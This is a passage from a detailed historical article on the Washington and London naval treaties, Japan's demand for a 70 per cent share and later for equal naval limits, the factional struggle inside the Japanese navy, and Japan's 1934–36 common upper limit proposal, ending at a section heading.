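# Japan's demand for equal naval limits and the end of the treaty ratios, 1934–36

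## The naval limits of 1922 and 1930

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers agreed by treaty to limit their fleets. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered the largest ships and held Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. A second treaty, which the same powers signed in London in 1930, extended similar limits to smaller warships. Japan had accepted the lower share at Washington, but in 1934 it asked for the same ceiling for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936.

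Navies of the period measured a fleet by its tonnage, the combined displacement of its ships. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. A ratio system limited each navy's tonnage relative to the others. The 5:5:3 ratio allowed Japan at most three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States.

### The conference at Washington

After the First World War, the victors competed to build warships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, the Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, Britain had laid down the huge battlecruiser *Hood*, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. The U.S. Navy states that a further proposal by President Woodrow Wilson in 1919 would have added more than 50 first-line ships, enough for the American fleet to surpass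 the British.

Britain could not easily match a programme on that scale. According to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the Admiralty had concluded in 1909 that it could no longer afford to build against the next two largest navies combined, and by 1913 Britain made only a quarter as much steel as the United States. Japan had far less industry than either. The United States could have won a building race, but its voters had just rejected Wilson's agenda, and Senator William Borah had won wide support for a resolution calling on the new president, Warren Harding, to hold a conference on arms limitation. Harding resisted at first, then took the idea over.

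Nine powers came to Washington in November 1921, but only Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy took part in the naval work, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. All nine discussed disputes over the Pacific and the Far East. Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships, scrap existing ones that he named, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. Britain and Japan gave up their 1902 alliance, which had made the Americans suspect collusion, and joined a looser four-power pact in its place. After about ninety days of bargaining, the five naval powers signed their treaty on 6 February 1922. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) records that they exchanged ratifications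 on 17 August 1923.

### What 5:5:3 meant in tons

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, which in ordinary speech meant battleships and battlecruisers. For ships still to be built, the treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) defines a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Article IV capped the capital ships of Britain and the United States at 525,000 tons each, those of Japan at 315,000, and those of France and Italy at 175,000 each. Japan's limit was therefore 60 per cent of the British or American one. The limits were in "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and supplied for war but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. A navy could therefore give its ships large fuel tanks for long ocean crossings while using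 little of its allowance.

The treaty also set qualitative limits, which apply to each individual ship, because a limit on total tonnage alone would have let each navy put its allowance into a few giant ships. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With every ship at the maximum size, the quantitative limits allowed fifteen ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan.

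Total aircraft carrier tonnage was limited to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy, which kept the same ratio among the first three. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could use hulls for them that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Warships other than capital ships and carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

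The ceilings were the tonnages the fleets would reach once new ships had replaced the old, and the fleets the treaty let the powers keep in the meantime did not match them. After some permitted completions and scrappings, Britain could retain 558,950 tons of capital ships, the United States 525,850 and Japan 301,320, which put Japan at about 57 per cent of the American figure and 54 per cent of the British. Japan was under its ceiling by less than 14,000 tons, less than half the tonnage of one new battleship. A ship qualified for replacement twenty years after its completion, and apart from two new British ships and some French and Italian building, no power could lay down a capital ship until November 1931.

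The treaty set equal limits for Britain and the United States. For Britain this was a retreat from centuries of naval supremacy. Hall sees an unforeseen benefit of the treaties in this, since Britain could cede the lead to the United States under the name of parity, with little friction and hardly anyone noticing.

The powers policed the limits by exchanging information. When a power replaced a ship, it had to tell the others which ship it was replacing, when it laid down and completed the new one, and the new ship's displacement and main dimensions. A ship due for scrapping had to lose its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and wireless within six months, and its owner had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within eighteen. Neither the Washington treaty nor its 1930 successor provided for inspectors.

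### Japan's smaller share and the Pacific bases

Japan's delegation did not want a 60 per cent ratio because its naval strategists doubted that such a fleet could win the battle that both Japanese and American war plans foresaw in the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the American side knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, as the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* recounts. In return for accepting 60 per cent, the chief Japanese delegate, the navy minister Admiral Tomosaburō Katō, demanded that the powers freeze their fortifications and naval bases on the Pacific islands.

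His demand rested on the fact that a battle fleet that crosses an ocean needs docks, repair yards and stores near the place where it will fight. Without them, it arrives weaker than it left. Fewer American and British bases in the western Pacific would therefore make up for some of the ships that Japan gave up. The Americans and the British accepted the idea with changes. The United States got the ratio, Japan got the freeze on bases, and Britain and Japan each kept a ship they prized, *Hood* and the new battleship *Mutsu*. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* likewise describes Japan as accepting lower strength in return for a pledge that the other two would not turn their Pacific islands into bases from which to challenge it.

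The freeze became Article XIX of the treaty, the non-fortification clause. In the places it covered, the three powers could build no new fortifications or naval bases, enlarge no repair or maintenance facilities and strengthen no coast defences, though they could replace worn-out equipment. The geography was the product of hard bargaining:

- For the United States, the clause covered its Pacific islands, including the Aleutians, but exempted Hawaii and the islands close to the coasts of the mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. The Philippines and Guam therefore fell under the freeze.
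- For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the island possessions east of the meridian of 110° east, but not those off Canada, nor Australia and its territories, nor New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain remained free to build a major base there.
- For Japan, it covered the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, the Ryukyus (the "Loochoo Islands" of the text), Formosa, the Pescadores and any Pacific islands it might later acquire. The main home islands stayed outside it.

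The clause let all three powers keep whatever they had already built, but it made Japan's 60 per cent ratio a greater military advantage in the waters near Japan than in mid-ocean. Any judgement of whether the ratio was fair to Japan has to take the clause into account. American naval officers who complained that they could no longer defend the Philippines were in effect arguing that Japan had done well.

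### The London treaty of 1930

The Washington treaty set no overall limit on cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the powers competed in building them. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, navies built "treaty cruisers" up to the full 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and France and Japan in particular used the lack of limits to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit these smaller ships, known as auxiliaries. The Americans wanted a 10:10:6 ratio, the Japanese wanted a better share, and the British quarrelled with the Americans over the size, guns and number of cruisers.

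The powers met again in London in January 1930, under pressure from the financial crash of October 1929 and eager to save money. The American navy secretary, Charles Adams, said in testimony printed by the U.S. Senate that his delegation's aims included equality with Britain and "a satisfactory relation" between the American and Japanese fleets. The formal sessions soon deadlocked over cruisers. Senator David Reed of the American delegation and the Japanese ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira then worked out a compromise in private talks, and the delegations signed the treaty on 22 April 1930.

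The treaty's central table, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limits the completed tonnage each navy could have on 31 December 1936. Heavy cruisers are those with guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers are those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. The totals and percentages are calculated from the treaty's figures.

| Category | United States (tons) | Britain and Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of United States |
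|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan had asked for 70 per cent, and its total fell only 1,290 tons short of that, although it received just 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. A 70 per cent share of heavy cruisers would have been 126,000 tons, 17,600 more than Japan was allowed. But equality in submarines put it 15,810 tons above a 70 per cent share, and it gained another 500 tons in destroyers. Admirals on both sides of the Pacific thought heavy cruisers essential to winning a battle, and for them a ton of submarine did not replace a ton of cruiser. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a newspaper report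 of March 1930 in which Admiral Kanji Katō, the chief of the naval staff (not the Katō who was minister in 1922), made this objection to the prime minister. He accepted the overall figure but called the 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, together with a bar on new submarines before 1936, impossible.

The compromise also softened the heavy-cruiser ratio by delaying it. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers to Japan's twelve, but it planned to complete only fifteen by 1935, and Article 18 barred it from finishing the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 and the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons came to about 72 per cent of the tonnage of fifteen American ships of 10,000 tons each, and about 68 per cent of the tonnage of sixteen. The share would fall to 60 per cent only in 1938, after the treaty had expired. The 60 per cent figure that offended the Japanese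 naval staff therefore never described the actual balance while the treaty was in force, but it was the position from which Japan would have to negotiate the next treaty.

Article 18 also let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Replacing all three would have brought its cruiser total to within two tons of Britain's. This option offered the Americans the equality with Britain they had sought, and it suited the British preference for many smaller cruisers.

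The London treaty kept the Washington ceilings on capital ships, but the powers agreed to lay down no replacements from 1931 to 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. The United States gave up three of its existing ships, Britain five and Japan one. That left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine, so the ratio by number of ships was now 5:5:3. By the tonnages listed in 1922, Japan's battle fleet was almost exactly 60 per cent of the size of the American fleet and nearly 64 per cent of the size of the British, whose ships were smaller on average than the American ones.

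France and Italy did not join the part of the treaty that limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 21, the escalator clause, therefore let any of the three powers that did join raise its own tonnage if it judged that ships built by a power outside these limits endangered its security. It had to notify the other two and give its reasons, and they could then raise their tonnage in proportion.

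### How the treaties could end

Both treaties could end on 31 December 1936 at the earliest, but the Washington treaty would continue past that date unless a party acted to end it. Under Article XXIII, any party could do so by giving the American government written notice of termination, known as denunciation. The treaty would then end for all five parties two years after the notice, but not before 31 December 1936. A state that wanted to be free of the treaty at the first opportunity therefore had to give notice by 31 December 1934. Notice also obliged all five parties to meet in conference within a year, which was the treaty's only provision for saving the limits once a party had decided to leave.

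Nearly all of the London treaty, including the whole table of limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, was due to expire on 31 December 1936 without any party having to give notice. Article 23 required the parties to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement. It also provided that nothing in the treaty should prejudice any party's position at that meeting, so Japan could sign in 1930 without conceding its heavy-cruiser share for good. The ban on new capital ships ended on the same date, so from January 1937 the three navies could begin to replace their ageing battleships. If the Washington treaty was no longer in force by then, there would be no limit on the size or number of the new ships.

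The 1922 treaty contained both the 5:5:3 ratio and the non-fortification clause agreed in exchange for it, and neither could be ended separately. Denouncing the treaty would therefore release Japan from its ceiling of 315,000 tons and, on the same day, release the United States and Britain from their promise to leave the island bases as they were.

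## Why Japan's navy turned against its 60 per cent share

In 1922 the Japanese government judged that a freeze on the American and British island bases was worth the loss of some battleships. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted this exchange. They had settled on 70 per cent of the American fleet as their minimum long before the Washington conference, and over the next twelve years they took control of the navy from the admirals who were willing to accept less.

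### The case for 70 per cent

In 1907 Japan adopted an Imperial Defence Plan that named the United States as the navy's hypothetical enemy. According to Nish's review of *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, the historian Sadao Asada's 2006 book on the Japanese navy, the planners already wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one. They expected to fight near home. Lighter Japanese ships would attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and Japan's battleships would then meet the remainder in a single decisive battle, as they had met the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. The military historian Jonathan Bailey calls this a strategy of "interception and attrition" and dates it from 1907 to 1940.

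The planners reached 70 per cent by a rule of thumb, which Zimm explains in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* (2009), drawing on Asada. Some Japanese strategists assumed that an approaching fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. An American fleet of 100 would be 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 70, just short of that threshold, but 67 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 60.

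In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat that helps show what was at stake. Suppose two fleets have equally good ships and every ship can fire at any enemy ship. Each fleet then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. If A and B are the numbers of ships and k is the rate at which one ship destroys others, then dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA. Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers, a result known as the square law. If A is the larger fleet and the two sides fight until B is destroyed, A has √(A² − B²) ships left, where A and B in the formula are the starting numbers.

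| Japanese fleet (American fleet = 100) | Japanese fighting strength (American = 100) | American ships left after a fight to the finish | American losses before the battle that would make it even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36 | 80 | 40% |
| 67 | 44 | 75 | 33% |
| 70 | 49 | 71 | 30% |

The middle row is the Japanese rule of thumb, since an attacker with 50 per cent superiority meets a defender two-thirds its size. A fleet of 70 is just above that threshold and a fleet of 60 is below it. The planners of 1907 cannot have taken their figure from Lanchester, who published seven years later. His equations also leave out armour, speed, gunnery and weather, and are based on numbers of ships, whereas the treaties limited tonnage. But they show how heavily the Japanese plan relied on attrition. The light forces had to eliminate three American ships in ten before the main battle if Japan had 70 per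 cent, and four in ten if it had 60. At 60 per cent they would also have fewer cruisers and destroyers for the task if the same ratio applied to those.

Zimm writes that American planners had their own rule, under which they expected a force to lose 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, through poor maintenance, fouled hulls, falling morale and enemy attacks. A fleet of 100 fighting 3,000 miles from its base would have the strength of a fleet of 70. It would be evenly matched against a Japanese fleet of 70, but 17 per cent stronger than a fleet of 60, or 36 per cent stronger by the square law. The Americans considered even this margin barely adequate.

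The two navies thus understood the difference between a 60 and a 70 per cent share in much the same way, which made the dispute hard to settle. A 70 per cent share would have made Japanese officers feel safe, but it would also have taken away the American fleet's prospect of winning in the western Pacific, and with it much of the protection that the United States could offer the Philippines. Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval adviser at the 1927 Geneva conference, was unusually blunt about this with the Japanese. According to *From Washington to London* (1994), Asada's study of the navy's politics in the 1920s, Jones told them that even a 50 per cent share would practically give Japan parity in its home waters, so 60 per cent was already generous.

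### Doubts about the doctrine

During the 1920s the heavy cruiser upset these calculations. The Naval General Staff, which drew up Japan's war plans, relied mainly on heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet before the decisive battle, but the Americans could build them too. According to a staff study of late 1929, an 8-inch gun had twice the firepower of a 6-inch gun, and such cruisers had the range to link the Philippines, Guam, Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians, which until then had been isolated outposts. The study described the Pacific as "seemingly reduced to an American lake". Distance had been Japan's main advantage, and longer-ranged ships were eroding it. By then Admiral Kanji Katō, the leading opponent of the treaties, had concluded that even 70 per cent was not enough.

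The staff cared about the absolute size of Japan's submarine force and little about the size of America's, because submarines did not fight other submarines. It wanted enough boats to attack the American battle fleet and put the requirement at 78,000 tons. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan equality in submarines but limited it to 52,700 tons, 25,300 tons short of what the plan required.

The plan relied on ambushes by submarines and light forces to wear down the American fleet as it approached. Zimm writes that the Japanese rehearsed these ambushes repeatedly in war games during the 1920s and early 1930s, but never once located the fleet and predicted its route quickly enough to concentrate their forces against it. By the square law, a defender who cannot count on attrition needs a fleet as large as the attacker's. Zimm connects the failures with calls to leave the treaties rather than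 to rethink the plan. From 1934 the American navy also gave up a direct dash to the Philippines and planned a slower advance, setting up bases along the way, which would leave its fleet less worn when it arrived.

Bailey raises another problem with the doctrine. As Japanese strategy grew more offensive, the planners moved the site of the decisive battle steadily east but hardly changed the ratios they had set for a defensive strategy. Japan would have needed a larger share to fight further from home and nearer to the American bases. The figure stayed at 70 per cent, which suggests that by the 1920s it had become a fixed commitment that the staff no longer recalculated when its plans changed.

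### Two admirals named Katō

Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister who accepted the 60 per cent ratio in 1922, had also wanted more. A telegram of November 1921 in the U.S. State Department's papers quotes a press statement in which he asked for "slightly greater than 60 percent" in total tonnage. But he had concluded that Japan could not afford to compete with American industry, so he thought it was worth accepting a smaller Japanese fleet in return for a treaty that limited the American one. Kanji Katō, an unrelated naval adviser at the conference, took the opposite view. When Japan accepted the ratio, he swore that "war with America starts today!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute history.

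Tomosaburō Katō became prime minister in 1922 and died the next year. Nish reports that Asada considered Katō the navy's last effective leader. After his death, the Navy Ministry, which managed budgets, personnel and relations with the cabinet, began to disagree with the Naval General Staff. Historians call the officers who accepted the limits the Treaty Faction and those who opposed them the Fleet Faction, though neither was an organised body. The Treaty Faction was strongest in the ministry and the Fleet Faction in the General Staff, but some officers did not fit this pattern.

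In 1927 Mineo Ōsumi was vice-minister of the navy and a confidant of Kanji Katō. At Geneva that summer the Japanese delegates worked out a compromise with the British under which Japan would take 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, at 60,000 tons. They calculated that this came to 68.7 per cent overall. Vice-Admiral Kobayashi, the chief naval adviser, urged Tokyo to accept. He argued that the terms would not harm Japan's defence, that a breakdown would speed up a naval race, that Japan would suffer if others blamed it for the failure, and that a better chance might not come soon. Ōsumi ordered the delegates to withdraw the proposal at once and warned them that the attitude of Britain and the United States might eventually force Japan "to fight to the death". The Americans also opposed 65 per cent, and the conference collapsed over the quarrel between Britain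 and the United States, so the Japanese government never had to choose between its delegates and its navy.

Two months later the navy minister, Keisuke Okada, ordered a full study of policy. Vice-Admiral Kichisaburō Nomura led the committee, and supporters of limitation dominated it. Their confidential report of September 1928 is the fullest statement of the Treaty Faction's case. The committee argued that Japan was vastly weaker than the Anglo-American powers in national strength, so it gained by keeping them tied to the 10:10:6 ratio even though its own fleet would be inferior. It also urged Japan to make every effort to avoid a war that would be decided by industrial capacity. The committee was hopeful about relations with the United States and saw no dispute serious enough to cause a war. A dissenting opinion attached to the report predicted that rivalry over the Chinese market would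 inevitably lead to one.

The committee and its dissenters agreed that Japan needed 70 per cent in auxiliary ships and must not bargain over this. The committee said that Japan had accepted 60 per cent in capital ships only in return for the freeze on Pacific bases, and so had never abandoned the older 70 per cent standard. Even the moderates had therefore committed themselves to a figure that the Americans had already rejected.

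In June 1929 Okada obtained the cabinet's approval for three principles: 70 per cent of the American tonnage in auxiliary ships as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Kanji Katō, now chief of the naval staff, pressed the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, to treat 70 per cent as "the rock-bottom ratio" and said that Japan would rather have no agreement than yield. Reijirō Wakatsuki, the civilian Hamaguchi chose to lead the delegation to London, privately thought that 65 or 67 per cent would be enough.

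### The quarrel over the right of supreme command

The London compromise of March 1930 almost met the first of the three principles and failed the other two. Katō told Hamaguchi that Japan had already surrendered parity by asking for only 70 per cent, and that the next concession had to come from the Americans. In the newspaper report that Castle sent to Washington, Katō also proposed, as a way out, that the government explore a political treaty for the Pacific that would cover Japanese-American relations over China. He seems to have thought that the number of cruisers Japan needed depended partly on how much the United States would object to Japanese policy there.

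Hamaguchi argued that a refusal would destabilise international relations and start an arms race that Japan could not win. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, was also hinting in London at a separate agreement with Britain if Japan held out. Hamaguchi finally sought an audience with the Emperor, who directed him to make every effort to conclude a treaty quickly. Katō had to give way, and the cabinet could now approve the compromise. Hamaguchi was also running the navy ministry while its minister, Takeshi Takarabe, was at the conference, so he cast the navy's vote for the compromise himself. Vice-Minister Katsunoshin Yamanashi stated the navy's objections at the cabinet meeting, but he had no vote.

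The opponents now attacked how the cabinet had made its decision. Under the constitution of 1889 the Emperor held supreme command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff claimed the right to advise him on it without going through the cabinet. The constitution also gave him the power to fix the size of the forces, but whether the cabinet or the staffs should advise him on that was open to dispute. Katō's supporters argued that the ministers had usurped the Emperor's right of supreme command by accepting a fleet size over the objection of the chief of the naval staff. If this argument had prevailed, no cabinet could have signed an arms treaty without the staff's consent.

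The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes attacks on the government by the General Staff, the opposition Seiyūkai party and right-wing civilians. The library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows that the navy itself was split. Takarabe, Yamanashi, Okada and Admiral Makoto Saitō backed the treaty, while Katō, his deputy Nobumasa Suetsugu and Heihachirō Tōgō, the victor of Tsushima, opposed it. Katō was open about his opposition. Time magazine reported that he refused an invitation to a farewell dinner for Castle, and that when Takarabe paid him a courtesy call on returning from London, it lasted only the five minutes that etiquette required.

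Hamaguchi won this fight too, with the support of public opinion and of Prince Saionji, the last surviving *genrō* (the elder statesmen who advised the Emperor). The Privy Council, which reviewed treaties before ratification, yielded, and Japan ratified on 2 October 1930. But Katō, who had resigned as chief of staff, joined the Supreme Military Council and kept his influence there. The navy demanded 500 million yen of new building to make up for the treaty's limits and refused to go below 378 million, although Hamaguchi's party had promised to cut spending. Six weeks after ratification a right-wing extremist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. The constitutional question remained unsettled, and later prime ministers knew what had happened to him. A group of young naval officers murdered one of them, Tsuyoshi Inukai, in May 1932, even though he had led the Seiyūkai's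 attack on the treaty.

### Permitted strength and ships afloat

The actual balance of ships was more favourable to Japan than the permitted ratio, because the United States had left much of its allowance unused. In the 1920s President Calvin Coolidge did not intervene when Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers but funded only two. At Geneva in 1927 the Japanese delegates could propose basing limits on auxiliaries on existing ships plus authorised building, since this would have given Japan slightly more than 70 per cent of the American figure.

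In the 1930s Japan's fleet was still larger relative to the American fleet than the treaty limits implied, because the United States was proportionally further below its limits. The ceilings for capital ships, carriers and smaller warships add up to 763,050 tons for Japan and 1,186,200 for the United States, which put Japan's limit at 64 per cent of the American one. Zimm puts the fleets of 1936 close to 10:7 in overall tonnage, after the Americans had failed to build up to their limits in cruisers and destroyers. If Japan had been exactly at its ceiling, a 10:7 ratio would put the American fleet about 96,000 tons below the American ceiling.

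Official tonnages also understated Japan's strength. To make up for having fewer ships, Japanese designers tried to give each one more fighting power than its American counterpart, which made the ships too heavy. Zimm estimates that the *Nachi* class of heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by at least 1,000 tons and more probably by 3,000. He suggests that such breaches probably forced Japan to end the treaty.

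The Japanese navy therefore had roughly the ratio it had always asked for, but only while the Americans chose not to build. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 and soon ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars spent on new warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, this meant more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years. Congress still had to vote the money, and a large warship took years to complete, so the Act had little immediate effect on the balance. But it made Japan's position under the treaties look much worse. If the Americans used their whole allowance, Japan's share would fall towards 64 per cent overall, and Japan could not legally respond.

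Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, believed that this possibility had surprised the Japanese navy. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), he wrote that Japan had based its naval policy on the premise that the United States would never build up to treaty strength. He thought the naval policy of Roosevelt's two predecessors, the apparent strength of the American pacifists and, more recently, the Depression had encouraged this belief. Some caution is needed because Grew was arguing for a larger American fleet, but the building figures support him. The Act cannot have caused the navy's hostility to the ratios, which was much older, but it removed the main practical reason for tolerating them.

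### The purge and the decision of September 1934

By then the Treaty Faction had lost control of the ministry. Ōsumi, who had rejected the Geneva compromise, was navy minister, and in 1933 and 1934 he pushed the faction's leading officers into retirement. They included Yamanashi, who had carried the ministry through the crisis of 1930, and Vice-Admiral Teikichi Hori, who had supported limitation since attending the Washington conference. The U.S. Naval Institute history credits Kanji Katō with the long bureaucratic campaign that removed such men from influence. The officers who could have defended the 60 per cent share from inside the navy were gone before the next negotiations began.

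Ōsumi's ministry also tried to win over the public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy had lost control of the debate after the London treaty and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. From the middle of 1933, the navy tried to regain control by speaking to the public in its own name, rather than relying on friendly journalists as it had before.

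The Foreign Office was more cautious. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1934, which summarises American diplomats' reports, traces the disagreement month by month. In early June Tsuneo Matsudaira, the ambassador in London, was still assuring the British that Japan had made no official claim for a higher ratio. On 14 June Grew reported that the Foreign Office and the navy differed over how Japan should end the Washington treaty. On 11 September a former vice-minister, Shigeru Yoshida, passed on an assurance from the foreign minister, Kōki Hirota, that Japan would not necessarily be as inflexible as the newspapers implied. Yoshida expanded on this in a letter the next day, which the embassy took as a hint that the cost of building ships might decide the matter. By 25 September Hirota was saying that the treaty should expire in 1936, though he hoped for an understanding on the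 size of future ships.

That month the government adopted the navy's policy of ending the Washington treaty and asking for one common upper limit for all three fleets. Rear-Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, whom Kanji Katō had counted on as a hard-liner in the 1930 delegation, took the plan to London. Prime Minister Okada, the former navy minister, had supported the 1930 treaty, as had his predecessor, Saitō, under whom most of the purge had taken place. Both belonged to the Treaty Faction, and the fact that they gave way shows how much power had moved to the officers below them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Katō's faction also ignored warnings from diplomats and army generals that provoking foreign hostility and an arms race was foolish.

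### Prestige, strategy, money and expansion

Strategy explains the demand for 70 per cent well, but the demand for equality less well. The navy had held to 70 per cent since 1907, both factions endorsed it for auxiliary ships, and American officers took it seriously enough to resist it. Katō's doubts about 70 per cent and the failure of the ambushes in war games offered a military argument for a larger share, but the public case was inconsistent. Grew noticed that the naval authorities and the press insisted that Japan could not defend its shores with less than parity, while the press and public boasted that its navy was already stronger than the American one and could easily defeat it.

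Prestige mattered more in the step from 70 per cent to equality. When the journalist Gareth Jones (1935) asked Ōsumi in March 1935 what terms he would consider fair, the minister said the three leading sea powers should "shake off the shackles of past circumstances" and meet on an equal footing. Grew reported in December 1934 that the Japanese public was determined to have naval equality at any cost, and he described the demand as one for parity with the United States "in principle if not in fact". The navy's own publicity had helped to create this feeling, which then made retreat harder.

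The strain on Japan's budget gave officials reasons both to keep naval limits and to end them. Grew calculated that the army and navy would take about 47 per cent of a 1935–36 budget of 2.19 billion yen, while the national debt was approaching a year's national income. The Foreign Office cited this strain in arguing for restraint. But a treaty ceiling also limited what the navy could claim from the treasury, and since 1931 the navy had been competing with an army that had become very popular through its campaign in Manchuria. The Dutch minister in Tokyo told Grew that the navy wanted to match the army's deeds "in order not to lose caste with the public". This is one diplomat's impression, but the navy's insistence on at least 378 million yen in 1930 shows that its leaders knew how to use a dispute over ratios to get ships built.

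The navy had connected its fleet with Japanese ambitions in China well before 1931. In 1928 Nomura's moderate committee described naval armament as a "silent power" that would deter the United States from obstructing Japanese policy there. The conquest of Manchuria, and Japan's departure from the League of Nations after being condemned for it, made a clash more likely and strengthened the officers who had predicted one. Grew wrote of men in the army, the navy and the patriotic societies who hoped to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies step by step, though he did not claim that the whole government shared their aims. Expansion after 1931 helps to explain why a fleet adequate for deterrence no longer satisfied the navy, though it cannot explain the origin of a demand that dated from 1907. Nish writes that when Japan revised its Imperial Defence Plan after leaving the treaties,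 the navy's demands included expansion to the south and the acquisition of oil.

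## What the common upper limit proposed

The plan that Yamamoto took to London would have replaced the treaties' unequal ceilings with what Japan called the common upper limit, a total tonnage that no navy could exceed and that would be the same for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japanese delegates argued for it in talks with the British and the Americans from October to December 1934, and again at the formal naval conference in London a year later. Admiral Osami Nagano restated it there on 15 January 1936, the day Japan announced that it would withdraw. The principle stayed the same over these fifteen months, but Japan left much of the detail open.

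### The terms of October 1934

Yamamoto outlined the plan to reporters before he explained it to the other governments. In an interview on 17 October, which appeared in the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Parleys* (1934), he promised a "cut and dried" scheme to replace ratios with "global tonnage", a single total for the whole fleet. All countries would have equal rights, and each would keep the minimum it needed to defend itself without menacing others, whatever the length of its coastline or sea routes. The next day Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, said his government did not yet know how far Japan wanted to change the treaties, according to a report to Washington by Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation.

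Japan never set the terms out in a single document. The delegates presented them orally, according to the Dominion's *London Naval Talks* (1934). At the end of October British Official Wireless' *Naval Talks in London* summarised them under two headings:

- The quantitative proposal was a common upper limit on total tonnage, with considerable freedom for each navy to divide its total among types of ship.
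- The qualitative proposal was a drastic limitation of "offensive" ships.

The freedom to divide the total mattered to Japan because the existing treaties set a separate limit for each category. Under a single total, Japan could have built the extra 25,300 tons of submarines that its naval staff wanted by giving up the same tonnage in other categories. The other navies could have shifted tonnage in the same way, and none of the three could have known what the others would build.

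Japan treated the two proposals as a package. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934) records Ambassador Matsudaira telling Simon in November that Japan would find it very difficult to accept limits on types of ship without a limit on total tonnage, because it might need to keep its freedom over types. Ōsumi, the navy minister, likewise told Jones in an interview the following March that the powers should first fix the ceiling, and then abolish or cut the ships with "formidable offensive power".

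Japan's case for changing the limits rested on technology. In a statement of 29 December 1934, carried in the United Press Association's *Full Security*, the Foreign Office in Tokyo argued that warships, aircraft and other weapons had developed so far that the existing treaties no longer protected Japan. Ōsumi likewise pointed to the greater mobility of modern fleets. Japan claimed that distance, which had made a 60 per cent share tolerable in 1922, now protected it less. American and Japanese delegates spent much of a meeting on 31 October debating whether technical improvements had altered relative security, according to a U.S. State Department telegram.

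Japan also rejected any ratio, even one more favourable than 5:5:3. In November a rumour spread that it would accept 5:4:4, with the largest share for Britain. The delegation denied this and said that Japan opposed the ratio system in any form, according to the Press Association's *Naval Arms*. In a speech the next day, Hiroshi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington (no relation of the former prime minister), called the alternative a "parity system", according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*. Davis later objected that an equal limit was itself a ratio, of 1:1:1. He was right arithmetically, but an equal ratio did not carry the mark of inferiority that the Japanese public resented.

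The delegates were less clear about which countries the limit would cover. Ōsumi spoke of the three leading sea powers, while Saito spoke of "all navies". At the conference Viscount Monsell, who headed the British Admiralty, had to reply to both versions. If the limit applied to every country, Italy, France and much smaller states would also have had the right to build up to it. The United Press Association reported that the Irish Free State's delegate said his own country would have "the same theoretical right".

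### Equality of right or equality of ships

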